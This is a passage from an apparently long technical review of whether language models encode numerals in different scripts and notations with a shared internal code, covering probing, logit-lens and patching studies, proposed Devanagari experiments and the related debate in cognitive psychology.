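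Plotting the probe's readings in the new notation against the true values would help explain its errors. If the readings are off by a constant, the points fall on a line parallel to the correct one. If the new notation uses the same axis more weakly, the line is flatter, and if the two codes are unrelated, the points form a cloud. A researcher can also re-estimate only the probe's constant term on a few numerals in the new notation, then test the probe on others. Changing the constant shifts every reading by the same amount, so any recovery in accuracy must come from information that the two notations encode along the same direction.

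### Which number is larger?

Yuchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to read from the end of the prompt which of the two numbers was larger. The classifiers were far more accurate than the models' own answers. The table gives both accuracies, followed by the models' accuracy after further training.

| Model | Own answers | Classifier | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the classifier's loss |
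|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers learned from 8,000 labelled problems while the models saw one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems closes most of the gap. The lowest scores also come partly from the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the correct answer in the example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. But the prompt can't fully explain the low scores,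 because Yuchi and colleagues report that models compare two numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, still got 5.8% of the mixed pairs wrong.

A classifier can succeed even if the model didn't compare the numbers. If the final state holds the two logarithms on separate axes, a linear classifier with weights 1 and −1 can do the subtraction itself. Close pairs provide better evidence. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on these pairs than comparing the two values read out separately, so the researchers infer that these models compare the numbers internally.

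For the last column, the researchers also rewarded the model during fine-tuning for making the correct answer readable by the classifier at a layer 90% of the way through the model. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, though Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The researchers take this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. But the extra reward is for the same judgement the model is learning to state, so it adds training on the task as well as changing the representation. Rewarding the model for making magnitudes readable, which would be closer to a test of number sense, didn't help.

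Models don't always use the information they have about numerals in scientific notation when they answer, perhaps because it appears too late. The most accurate probes for these numerals were near the last layers, which probably leaves the model too few layers to use the information. Across the seven models, the accuracy of probes in the first three layers correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers, even though those probes were fairly inaccurate.

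### "5+3" and "five plus three"

Before these transfer tests, Wu and colleagues looked for a shared space by comparing hidden states directly. They wrote each of 1,123 additions and multiplications in digits and in English words, then measured the cosine similarity of every pairing.

The researchers discount their finding that exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", were the most alike. A digit and its English name have similar embeddings, so even a method that ignored word order and arithmetic would rate the translations as similar. They consider it more interesting that other expressions with equal values were also more alike than those with different values. However, the equal-value group seems to include the 1,123 exact translations, about 8% of its total, because the 13,293 pairings listed with equal values and the 1,247,836 with different values add up to 1,123 × 1,123,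 which is every possible pairing. If the group's average also includes the translations, it is higher than it would be without them.

Cosine similarity also depends heavily on form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, across nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, hidden states were more alike when words shared a form than when they shared a meaning. Two notations that share no characters could therefore have low similarity even if a single probe could read both.

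The evidence for English number words came from a second method, the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to a middle layer, as if it were the last, to show which words that layer's state is closest to. Wu and colleagues used it on unfinished equations such as "8=5+", where the next number has to be 3. In Llama 3, "three" and "3" were about equally likely until around layer 25, after which the digit became more likely. The number words were therefore accessible in the middle layers, but this is a weaker result than the one for Chinese text, where the English word was clearly more likely than the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31.

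They also used number words to change sums written in digits. For "4=1+3", they took the difference between the states that precede "two" and "three" in English sentences and added it at the plus sign. At the best strength, the models wrote 4=1+2+1 in more than 90% of cases, so a direction derived from words can control digits. The final "+1" is weaker evidence, because a model that has already written 4=1+2 can complete the equation by adding 1. The intervention was also close to the output, at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, so it may have affected the choice of the next token more than the representation of the numbers in the sum.

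*The Latin Substrate* later supported the general pattern. It used the logit lens on models converting Malayalam words into five other scripts, and often found pieces of the word in Latin letters before the model produced the target script. But *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* shows that the logit lens is biased towards English. The tuned lens, which first learns to convert each layer's states into the format of the last layer, gave more weight to the languages in the task. However, it may bias the result towards the language that the model is about to write. Neither study tested numerals, so it is unclear whether "three" would still appear in the middle layers under a tuned lens.

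### The nearest evidence from other scripts

No published study seems to have trained a probe on Western numerals and tested it on Arabic-Indic, Devanagari or Chinese ones. In the closest test, Levy and Geva trained digit probes on Western numerals, and the probes correctly read most English number words. De Varda and colleagues applied probes trained on problems written in digits to problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words, but those probes predict whether the model's answer will be right, not what the numbers are.

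Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math separated odd from even numbers along one direction and sizes along another, whether the numbers were written as digits or English words. The two directions were nearly perpendicular (88.8°). They fitted these directions to both formats together, so the result doesn't show that a direction learned from digits alone would work for words. They also used only the numbers 1 to 9.

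In a task other than arithmetic, a probe has worked across languages and on Devanagari text. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied how models match names across scripts, with prompts in English, Hindi and Marathi. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94.2% of the time within English and 92.5% across prompt languages. On Marathi prompts it reached 95.4%, although the model's own answers were no better than chance. Names are easier to match than numbers in one way, because their spelling in both scripts follows the same sounds, whereas ७ and 7 share neither shape nor sound.

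*Beyond Language* trained probes to recognise 18 kinds of reasoning in one format, such as English, Chinese, code or mathematical notation, and tested them on another. Depending on the model, the probes were right 33–60% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. However, the same examples appeared in every format, with the same people and numbers, so a probe could have recognised an example by those details instead of its reasoning. A test of numerals therefore needs different numbers in training and testing.

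### Testing a probe on २७

A useful experiment would be to train a probe on numerals like 1729 and apply it, unchanged, to numerals like १७२९. The model's tokeniser should produce the same number of tokens for a numeral in either script. Llama 2 is a good candidate because its tokeniser splits Western numerals into single digits, and *The Latin Substrate* notes that it has single tokens for Devanagari characters. The experimenter would need to check that those characters include the digits.

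The probe should be tested on numbers that were absent from its training data in both scripts. The magnitude probe in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had 4,096 dimensions and was fitted to only 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly in every layer, including layers where the fit was meaningless. Using four-digit numbers would avoid this problem because there are thousands of them. Keeping to one length would also stop the probe from relying on the number of tokens, which is the same in both scripts and could produce transfer without any knowledge of Devanagari digits.

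A magnitude probe can do well using only the first digit, which alone gives an R² of about 0.98 for evenly spread four-digit numbers. The experiment should therefore probe the second, third and fourth digits separately and report accuracy for each.

Before testing transfer, the researcher has to check that a probe trained and tested on Devanagari works. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes for grammatical agreement in 17 languages and found worse transfer between less similar languages. This pattern is not clear evidence about shared representations, because in four languages the probe was no better than chance even on its own language, so there was nothing to transfer. Similarly, if a Devanagari probe failed on Devanagari, the failure of a probe trained on Western digits to read Devanagari would not be evidence for or against a shared code.

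Probing experiments also need to control for script identity. *The Latin Substrate* found that adding the average difference between the states for two scripts was enough to switch Llama 3.1 8B's output from one script to the other. A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also turned output in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai into Latin letters. So a single average difference captures much of what marks a script, at least in running text. Subtracting each script's average state before applying the probe would remove this marker and any constant offset it causes. The averages have to come from the same set of numbers in both scripts, or the subtraction would also remove real differences in numerical size.

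Another check would use scrambled digit values. The researcher scores the probe's readings of Devanagari numerals such as १७२९ against their true values, here 1729, and then against the values they would have if the ten digits were reassigned at random, so that १ might count as 6 and ७ as 2. The script and the number of tokens stay the same. If the readings fit the true values no better than the scrambled ones, the apparent transfer comes from something other than the digits.

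The researcher should run all these tests in every layer, choose the best layer using one set of numbers, and report that layer's results on another set. The pattern of results would then distinguish between several possibilities.

| Devanagari probe on Devanagari | Western probe on Devanagari | After subtracting the averages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The number isn't linearly readable in Devanagari |
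| Works | Fails | Fails | Separate codes, or a probe that relies on a feature of Western numerals |
| Works | Fails | Works | A shared code with a script marker added |
| Works | Works | Works | A shared code that the probe can read directly |

The second row is the hardest to interpret, and training the probe on more scripts would help. A probe trained on Western, Arabic-Indic, Bengali and Thai digits together would be less likely to rely on features specific to one script. If it still failed on Devanagari, separate codes would become the more likely explanation.

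Chinese has both positional numerals (一七二九) and multiplicative ones (一千七百二十九), which allows a comparison that the other scripts don't. If a probe trained on Western numerals could read the first form but not the second, that would suggest that the model had linked the digits of the two scripts but not the two ways of building a number.

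## Causal tests: whether notations share the same circuits

Probes show only what information a hidden state contains. Researchers test whether a model uses that information by changing its internal activity and checking whether its answer changes. They have done this for sums in digits, sums in number words and questions about months, but apparently never for digits in two scripts.

### Readable but unused

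In letter counting, a probe's readings can be far more accurate than the model's own answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the models did little better. Yet linear probes could read the count from the hidden state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on.

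Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often work out the right count and then suppress it in the last layers. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the gap itself. They trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe may have extracted the count from spelling information that the model never used for counting. They also measured suppression only on questions the model got wrong. Their measure was the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, which must be positive by the last layer when the model is wrong, so some growth in the later layers is inevitable.

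A representation can also work for one readout and not for another. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn 1 into 2 and Monday into Tuesday. Attention heads are parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, the researchers learned to split the representation of a token like 1 or Monday into its position in a sequence and the kind of sequence it belongs to. They could then combine February's position with the kind of sequence taken from the numeral 1, which should give 2.

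Gould and colleagues tried this on the Roman numerals I to XII, which were not in the training data. When combined with the kind taken from 1, nine of the twelve gave the right Western numeral. The exceptions were I, V and X, which became 9, 22 and 24, their positions in the alphabet. This is good evidence that Roman and Western numerals share part of a code, at least for small numbers that are single tokens. But the successor head didn't always produce the next item when given recombined representations, because some that were close enough to the real ones to decode correctly were not close enough for the head to use.

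### From patching to attribution patching

To see how researchers score a patch, take the prompts 44 + 22 = and 44 − 22 =, which a model answers with 66 and 22. A researcher runs the minus prompt, replaces some of its activity with activity from the plus prompt, and measures how far the model's preference moves towards 66. Let $m$ be log P(66) − log P(22). The fraction of the preference that the patch restores is

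$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{minus}}}{m_{\text{plus}} - m_{\text{minus}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 6 for the plus prompt and −4 for the minus prompt, and the patch raises it from −4 to −1. Then $R$ is 3/10, so the copied activity accounts for part of the difference. The model would still answer 22, so looking only at its answers would miss the effect. For that reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a continuous measure like this one.

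The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying activity from the plus run into the minus run tests whether that activity is sufficient for the answer 66, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two units both signal addition and the later layers need only one of the signals. Copying either unit's activity into the minus run is then enough to restore 66, but replacing the activity of just one unit in the plus run doesn't change the answer.

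*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and second prompt can change which parts of a model seem important. Some ways of disrupting a prompt may push the model into states it doesn't reach in normal use. Swapping a plus for a minus largely avoids this, because both prompts are ordinary arithmetic problems.

Testing every unit separately takes too long. Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 units in the feed-forward part of each of its 32 layers (the part that works on one token at a time), so a single problem would need about 450,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the preference is to each unit. The score for unit $i$ is

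$$\text{attrib}_i = \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(x')$ are the unit's activity on the plus and minus prompts, and $M$ is the preference rescaled to run from 0 on the minus prompt to 1 on the plus prompt. The derivative is the slope of $M$ on the minus prompt.

The estimate assumes that this slope is constant between the two values. Suppose a unit's activity $a$ is 0 on the minus prompt and 4 on the plus prompt, and $M$ depends on it as $a^2/16$. Copying the unit then restores the whole preference, but its attribution score is 0 because the slope at $a = 0$ is 0.

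### The same sums in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching on 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Each problem has two or three numbers, each two or three digits long. Half of the problems require a carry. One worked example in the same format preceded each problem.

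For each model and format, the researchers averaged the attribution scores over the problems and took the top 1% of units as the circuit. The table compares the three circuits for words with the one for digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Share of units in common | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
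| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits of $k$ units each have $I$ units in common, then

$$J = \frac{I}{2k - I}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{I}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

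For English, this gives 0.29/1.145, or about a quarter. Two randomly chosen sets of 1% would share only 1% of their units, a Jaccard index of about 0.005. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, each circuit has about 4,600 units, so a Jaccard index of 0.145 would mean about 1,160 shared units, compared with 46 by chance.

The circuits are clearly related, but it is hard to tell how closely. Random sets of units are an easy baseline to beat, since some units probably matter for almost any task with a short answer. A circuit for an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities, would be a better baseline, but De Varda and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report how many units two circuits share when estimated from different halves of the digit problems, which would give an upper limit. The 25% overlap would be large if that limit were 40%, but small if it were 95%.

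Low accuracy may itself reduce the overlap. The researchers derive the scores from the model's own answers, right or wrong, which lets them find the circuit the model uses. But a typical model gets more than 90% of Italian problems wrong. If its activity varies a lot between those failures, the average will be noisy and the top 1% will include many units by chance. The Italian circuit could then look different from the digit circuit even if the model uses the digit circuit whenever it gets an Italian problem right.

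The correlations across models have an equally simple alternative explanation. Better models may be more accurate when numbers are written as English words and also have more consistent circuits, without one causing the other. With only 13 models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### What these circuits leave out

The method scores only feed-forward units, and only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Both restrictions limit what it can show about numerals. The model probably turns "forty-four" into a number earlier, at the tokens of the numeral itself, and the method excludes units at those tokens from the circuit.

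Both prompts in a pair also contain the same numbers. A unit that responds to 44 in the same way in 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 shows no difference between the two, so it scores zero however much the answer depends on it. The circuit therefore consists of units that respond to the operation or to the result. De Varda and colleagues' overlap measures how similarly a model calculates and prepares its answer in two formats, not whether "forty-four" and 44 have the same representation.

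The format of the answer may also lower the overlap. If the model answers in words, as the worked example presumably leads it to, it has to compute different things at the last token of the prompt in each format. With digits, Llama has to produce 66 as one token. With English words, it first has to produce something like "sixty", which requires only the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues found that small models compute in advance only what they need for the next token, so some of the difference between the circuits could come from how the model writes the answer.

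A useful variation would keep the question in words but ask for the answer in digits. If the overlap rose sharply, much of the difference would be due to the output's notation.

### Predicting which problems a model gets right

De Varda and colleagues also added up each problem's attribution scores on the units of the digit circuit to estimate how much of the model's preference depends on those units. Models were more likely to answer a problem correctly when its total was higher, with a median correlation across models of 0.38 for English, 0.32 for Spanish and 0.29 for Italian. When the total was low, the answer was almost always wrong, but a high total didn't guarantee a right one.

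These correlations are modest, since 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared the circuit's total with two probes trained to predict success and two measures of the model's confidence. For English, the total explained 11.0% of the variation and the best confidence measure explained 11.9%. For Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. The circuit did at least as well as the probes in every format, although the probes had the advantage of training on 2,000 problems written in digits and labelled as right or wrong.

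Difficulty could explain some of this. Problems with two short numbers and no carry are easier in every format, and they may also produce a cleaner signal in the digit circuit. The comparison doesn't control for problem length, although the confidence measures probably capture some of the difficulty. Calculating the correlations separately for, say, two-digit additions without a carry would show how much of the effect remains.

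Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers repeated this analysis with real patches. They ran each problem with its signs reversed, then copied in the digit circuit's activity from the original version. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format, the model was right more often on problems where this patch restored more of the preference. This link was much stronger for the digit circuit than for random units from the same layers.

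Another check suggests that the circuit predicts success across notations only when it is estimated from problems the model solved correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit estimated from 1,600 correctly solved problems in digits predicted success on problems in words, with correlations of 0.30–0.38. A circuit estimated from 400 incorrectly solved problems in digits had correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. However, the second circuit is also noisier because it was estimated from fewer problems. Using 400 correctly solved problems for the first circuit would have made the comparison fairer.

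When the researchers chose problems so that each format had 80% correct answers, the circuit from each of the four formats, not just digits, predicted success in the other three. Circuits from one language's number words best predicted success in other languages' number words, with correlations of up to 0.53, but they also predicted success in digits, with correlations of 0.26–0.28. These results fit a set of arithmetic units shared by all four formats, plus others shared only by the word formats.

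### The same units can have different codes

The real patches always copied activity within one notation. De Varda and colleagues copied activity from one Italian sum into another, using the units that matter for digits. This shows that those units affect the answer in Italian, but not that a pattern of activity stands for the same number in both notations. A unit could respond to results ending in 6 for digits and to results ending in 2 for Italian words, and still count as shared. Riemenschneider and Frank's small models had this kind of mismatch.

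Testing for a shared representation requires moving activations between notations. *Beyond Language* did this with whole passages, replacing the state at the last token of one version of a passage with the state from another version. It then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. About 65–73% did when the English state replaced the one from mathematical notation, and 16–22% when it replaced the one from code.

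The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a patch with no effect would score 100%. The overlap was also highest in the earlier layers, where a model has the most opportunity to recover the original content from the other tokens. Patching from a passage with different content would have controlled for this.

The choice of source also determines what a successful repair means. Suppose a model gets "forty-four plus twenty-two" wrong, and a researcher fixes the answer by copying late activity from its run on 44 + 22. The model has already computed 66 by that stage of the digit run, so the patch may simply insert the answer rather than restore the model's ability to add the numbers in the question. Copying from 31 + 15 would distinguish the two explanations, because an answer of 46 would mean the patch carried the result, while 66 would mean it restored the ability to add.

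Changing a problem's format doesn't always test notation. A researcher can write 44 + 22 as a line of Python or as a story about apples, but if all the versions contain the numerals 44 and 22, the model starts from the same number tokens each time. Shared circuits would then show that addition doesn't depend on the surrounding text, but not whether it depends on the numerals.

### Moving a sum from months to digits

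Feucht and colleagues come closest to a proper transfer between notations. They patched between questions about months, written in words, and additions, written in digits. The two prompts contained different numbers, so an unchanged answer couldn't count as a success.

They copied only a small part of the state. They found it with distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the hidden state whose values, when swapped between two prompts, change the answer in a predicted way. They trained it separately for each task and then combined the directions for the two tasks, at most 24 out of 4,096. The training never included a transfer between tasks, so the format of the sum must already have been similar in both.

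The patches also showed that the model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong. The model always answered correctly when the sum stayed within 12, but only 55% of the time when it had to wrap around to the next year. On questions it got wrong, copying the activity into an addition problem still produced the right sum in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For "twenty months after October", for example, it failed to convert 30 into June. This is stronger evidence of an unused result than a probe can give, because the model's own later layers turned the copied activity into the right number.

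The weekday results were less tidy. Sums from weekday questions came out about 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. Feucht and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but the result shows that a model can use the same addition mechanism for two kinds of input even when it numbers them differently.

The inputs may also reach the shared neurons differently. Each neuron in this part of Llama multiplies two signals. In ordinary additions, both signals respond to both numbers in all 28 addition neurons. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 receive one number through each signal. The shared addition step therefore doesn't show whether "six" and 6 are encoded the same way when they reach these neurons.

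### A small adder inside a large circuit

Feucht and colleagues' results are compatible with de Varda and colleagues' overlap of 0.145, although they seem to suggest much more sharing. A circuit in de Varda and colleagues' study has about 4,600 units in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Even if all 28 addition neurons belonged to the circuits for both digits and English words, they would account for only 0.6% of each. A Jaccard index gives every unit equal weight, so sharing these neurons would barely raise it, even if they performed much of the addition.

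The studies also differ in which problems they include. Feucht and colleagues looked for their directions using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and most of their sums are small. De Varda and colleagues included every problem on which the plus and minus versions gave different answers, and in Spanish and Italian most of those answers were wrong. A model could use one adder whenever it interprets the number words correctly and still have a low average overlap, because it often fails to interpret them.

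Earlier work on counting is also consistent with a shared core, though the evidence is thin. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that Llama 2 7B uses similar attention heads to continue sequences of numerals, English number words and months. Removing those heads also disrupted counting in Spanish, but the test used only two sequences of Spanish number words because the model could complete few others.

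### Patching ७ into a Western sum

Replacing the model's internal state for the 4 in "4 + 2 =" with its state for the Devanagari digit ७ (7) would settle whether digits in different scripts share the same circuit. If the model treats the substituted state as a seven, its answer should change from 6 to 9.

Patching the first number can't transfer a finished answer from the source prompt. In a source prompt such as ७ + ५ =, the ५ and the sum come after the ७, so the state at ७ can't contain anything about them.

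The patch has to be made early enough to affect the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the state at a weekday's own token had no effect after about layers 15 to 17, because the model had already copied the information to the end of the prompt. When Levy and Geva edited single digits, they suspected that some information had moved even before layer 3. An answer of 6 could therefore mean that information about the 4 had already reached later tokens.

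At the other extreme, patching before the first layer is the same as typing ७ + 2 =. If the model answers 9, it can read a sum in mixed scripts, but a model with separate codes for the two scripts might also do that. Results at later layers are ambiguous in the same way whenever the researcher copies the whole state.

Suppose again that the state for a number $n$ is $nu$ in Western digits and $nv$ in Devanagari, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular, and that the later layers add the components along both. Replacing $4u$ with $7v$ then gives 7, and the model outputs 9 even though the two codes have nothing in common. To avoid mistaking this for a shared code, the researcher can first use Western sums alone to find the directions that carry the value of Western digits, then copy only the part of the state for ७ that lies along them.

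| What the researcher copies from ७ into 4 + 2 = | Answer with separate codes | Answer with a shared code |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 9 | 9 |
| Only the directions that carry the value of Western digits | 2 | 9 |

If the scripts have separate codes, ७ has no component along $u$, so the second patch changes the 4 to a 0 and the answer to 2. A real model wouldn't give such a clean result, but its answer shouldn't track the Devanagari digit's value. If it does, the two scripts share a code that the model uses.

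Distributed alignment search could find the directions, though perhaps imperfectly. For ordinary additions, Feucht and colleagues' directions for a single number gave the predicted answer only 62–64% of the time, compared with 93–98% for months. They looked for these directions at the end of the prompt, and the method might work better at the number itself. Either way, the fair benchmark for ७ is a Western 7's success rate with the same directions, not 100%.

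Ten digits also provide very few examples, but if a model splits numbers into single digits, the researcher can create more by patching digits inside longer numbers. For example, copying the state at ७ over the state at the 4 in 46 + 21 = should change the answer from 67 to 97. The model also needs a single token for each Devanagari digit. Otherwise, the researcher would have to replace the state of a whole Western digit with the state at the last byte of ७.

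Other patches would help interpret the result. Copying ४ (4) over the Western 4 should leave the answer at 6. Copying a Devanagari letter should not produce any particular number. The researcher should also record every answer, not just the success rate. If ७ (7) consistently acted as 3 and ८ (8) as 4, the two scripts would share a set of directions, but the same direction would stand for different numbers in each, as seems to happen with weekdays in Llama.

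The model could also answer ९, the Devanagari nine. *The Latin Substrate* found that patching a small set of attention heads was enough to switch a model's output to another script for most of the languages it tested. Patching the whole state might transfer the script along with the value, so the scoring should accept the answer in either script and count the two separately.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses translation prompts that vary the input language, the output language and the concept independently, so a researcher can see which of the three a patch changes. This design is a good template for numerals, where a test would vary the script of the question, the script of the answer and the number in the same way.

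*RomanLens* (2025) gives some reason to expect success. It copied the states of Hindi words into a prompt that translated from Malayalam to Italian, and the results were almost identical whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters. But words, like names, are easier to match across scripts than digits are, and translation requires only their meaning. To add numbers written in Devanagari, the model must also work out the value of each digit before the layers that do the addition. Models' low accuracy in unfamiliar scripts suggests that they often fail to do this.

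## What invariance would show about abstract quantity

If a probe trained on numerals like 1729 also worked on numerals like १७२९, and a state copied from one script worked in the other, the model would have passed every test so far. It would treat the two numerals as equivalent, but it might still not represent how many 1,729 is. An atlas index that lists Munich and München under one entry also treats two names as equivalent, without representing any quantity.

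A little algebra shows how wide this gap is. Let $h$ be a code that gives matching numerals the same state, so that $h(s(n)) = h(t(n))$ for every number $n$ in the notations $s$ and $t$. Now shuffle the numbers with any permutation $\pi$ and define a second code:

$$g(s(n)) = h(s(\pi(n))), \qquad g(t(n)) = h(t(\pi(n)))$$

The two right-hand sides are equal, so $g$ is exactly as independent of notation as $h$. But $g$ might assign 1729 the state that $h$ assigns 6. Invariance doesn't constrain which state goes with which number, so evidence about quantity has to come from something other than invariance.

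### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s over whether people convert all numerals into a single code. McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, proposed a model of number processing, supported by evidence from people with brain damage. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, explains that in this model the mind turns every numeral into one internal code, calculates with that code, then turns the result into digits or words. The code lists quantities with their powers of ten, so 5030 becomes {5}10EXP3, {3}10EXP1, meaning five thousands and three tens.

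McCloskey's best evidence is that brain damage can disrupt one step of number processing and spare the others. Asked for 4 + 5, one patient said "eight" and wrote 5, but picked 9 from a list of answers. This patient could apparently read the numerals and add them, but couldn't say or write the answer. Another patient got 451 of 2,300 single-digit multiplications wrong, yet carried out the steps of long multiplication in the right order. These cases show that understanding, calculating and producing numbers are separable, but they are weaker evidence that only one code connects them.

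Campbell and Clark (1988) reject the single code. As McCloskey summarises their view, many codes (sounds, written forms, images, approximate magnitudes) activate one another, and the mixture varies between people. McCloskey objects that they don't specify which codes people use for which tasks, so their view makes no clear predictions. But later evidence favours them on arithmetic. Adults are slower and less accurate at "four + five" than at 4 + 5. They also report counting or breaking the problem into parts, rather than recalling the answer, up to 50% more often with words than with digits. If people converted both notations into a single code before calculating, that wouldn't explain why the notation changes their method.

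Stanislas Dehaene's 1992 triple-code model combines the two positions. It has a code for digits, a verbal code for counting and arithmetic facts, and a magnitude code for comparing and estimating. Only the magnitude code is independent of notation.

The classic evidence for a shared magnitude code is the distance effect. People take longer to decide that 8 is larger than 6 than to decide that 8 is larger than 2, and the pattern is much the same for digits and words. In *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes* (2009), Cohen Kadosh and Walsh argued that such results are mostly failures to find a difference between notations. Brain scans have the same weakness. A scanner's smallest unit of volume contains about 1.25 million neurons, so two separate populations within it can look like one.

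Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's own best evidence comes from magnetic stimulation of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the brain's parietal lobe that is important for processing numbers. Participants first saw the digit 7 repeatedly for 45 seconds. Stimulation then affected their judgements of digits, most strongly for 7, but not their judgements of number words. When they had repeatedly seen a number word, stimulation affected their judgements of number words but not of digits. They also cite a study of monkeys that had learned to match the shapes 1 to 4 with sets of dots. Most number-sensitive neurons in the monkeys' parietal cortex responded to either shapes or dots, and hardly any responded to both.

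The journal printed the article with replies from other researchers. By Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's count, 7 commentators defended an abstract code, 10 agreed that the codes are separate and 11 took neither side. In *Brain neural activity patterns yielding numbers are operators, not representations*, Freeman and Kozma (2009) rejected the terms of the debate because the brain patterns they had recorded changed with context and experience even when the stimulus stayed the same.

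Dehaene's reply has the strongest evidence on the other side. In one experiment, people saw a number too briefly to notice it, then a second number. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus was lower when the two had the same value, whether or not they were in the same notation. In another, a decoder trained on brain activity for digits also worked on activity for dots, which tests for a shared representation much as a transfer probe does in a language model. Dehaene also points out that neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded alike to shapes and dots. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh attribute this similarity to the monkeys' strategy for the task.

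Part of the disagreement is over what "abstract" means. For Dehaene, a code is abstract if behaviour depends only on the size of the numbers. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh require the same neurons to respond whatever the notation. Pesenti and Andres (2009), in *Common mistakes about numerical representations*, reject both definitions and define abstractness by format. By their definition, a mental number line wouldn't be abstract even if every notation led to it, because it has spatial properties such as length and direction. McCloskey's code would be abstract, because it is a set of statements about powers of ten. Piazza and Izard (2009) ask about a harder case, in which each notation has its own group of neurons, but the groups are so tightly linked that activity in one always spreads to the other.

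Transfer probes and patching test language models against a standard similar to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's. Researchers can apply it more precisely to models than to brains because they can read and change every unit in a model. But a model that met this standard could still represent numbers in any of several formats, including one with no information about their size.

### Conversion to a familiar notation

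A model might give १७२९ and 1729 the same internal state because it converts the first into the second. The match would then show only that the model can translate between scripts. Whether it represents quantity would depend on how it processes 1729.

McCloskey considered a human version of this idea, in which people convert digits into words without working out what they mean. One objection was that the rules would be about as complicated as understanding the number, since a 2 can become "two", "twelve" or "twenty" depending on its place. Another was that people have to understand numerals anyway, for example to judge whether a price is reasonable. The first objection doesn't apply to Devanagari, where ten fixed digit substitutions are enough. The second assumes that the reader understands quantities, which may not be true of a language model. Conversion without meaning is therefore more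 plausible for १७२९ than for "one thousand seven hundred and twenty-nine".

People may do something similar. In 2008, Ganor-Stern and Tzelgov showed participants pairs of Western and Arabic-Indic digits and asked whether the two signs looked the same. Participants had more trouble answering "different" for 8 and ٨, which have the same value, than for 8 and ٢ (2). But there was no distance effect, so they didn't seem to be comparing magnitudes. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh suggest that they recognised both signs as an eight, perhaps by its name, without processing its magnitude.

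Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Participants judged which of two digits was physically larger, and the digits' numerical values interfered with their judgements even when one digit was Western and the other Arabic-Indic. Ganor-Stern replies that this is especially strong evidence for a common code. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh answer that each digit could activate its own code, with the conflict arising only when the person chooses a response.

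A similar test for a model would check whether its confidence that १७२९ is smaller than another number grows with the ratio between them. A ten-entry table alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The table could still lead to a pivot that represents size, just as someone who translates every price into English still knows what things cost. The English number words that Wu and colleagues found in the middle layers are a possible pivot, but finding them there doesn't show whether the model represents magnitude in those layers.

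### 1729 in base 8

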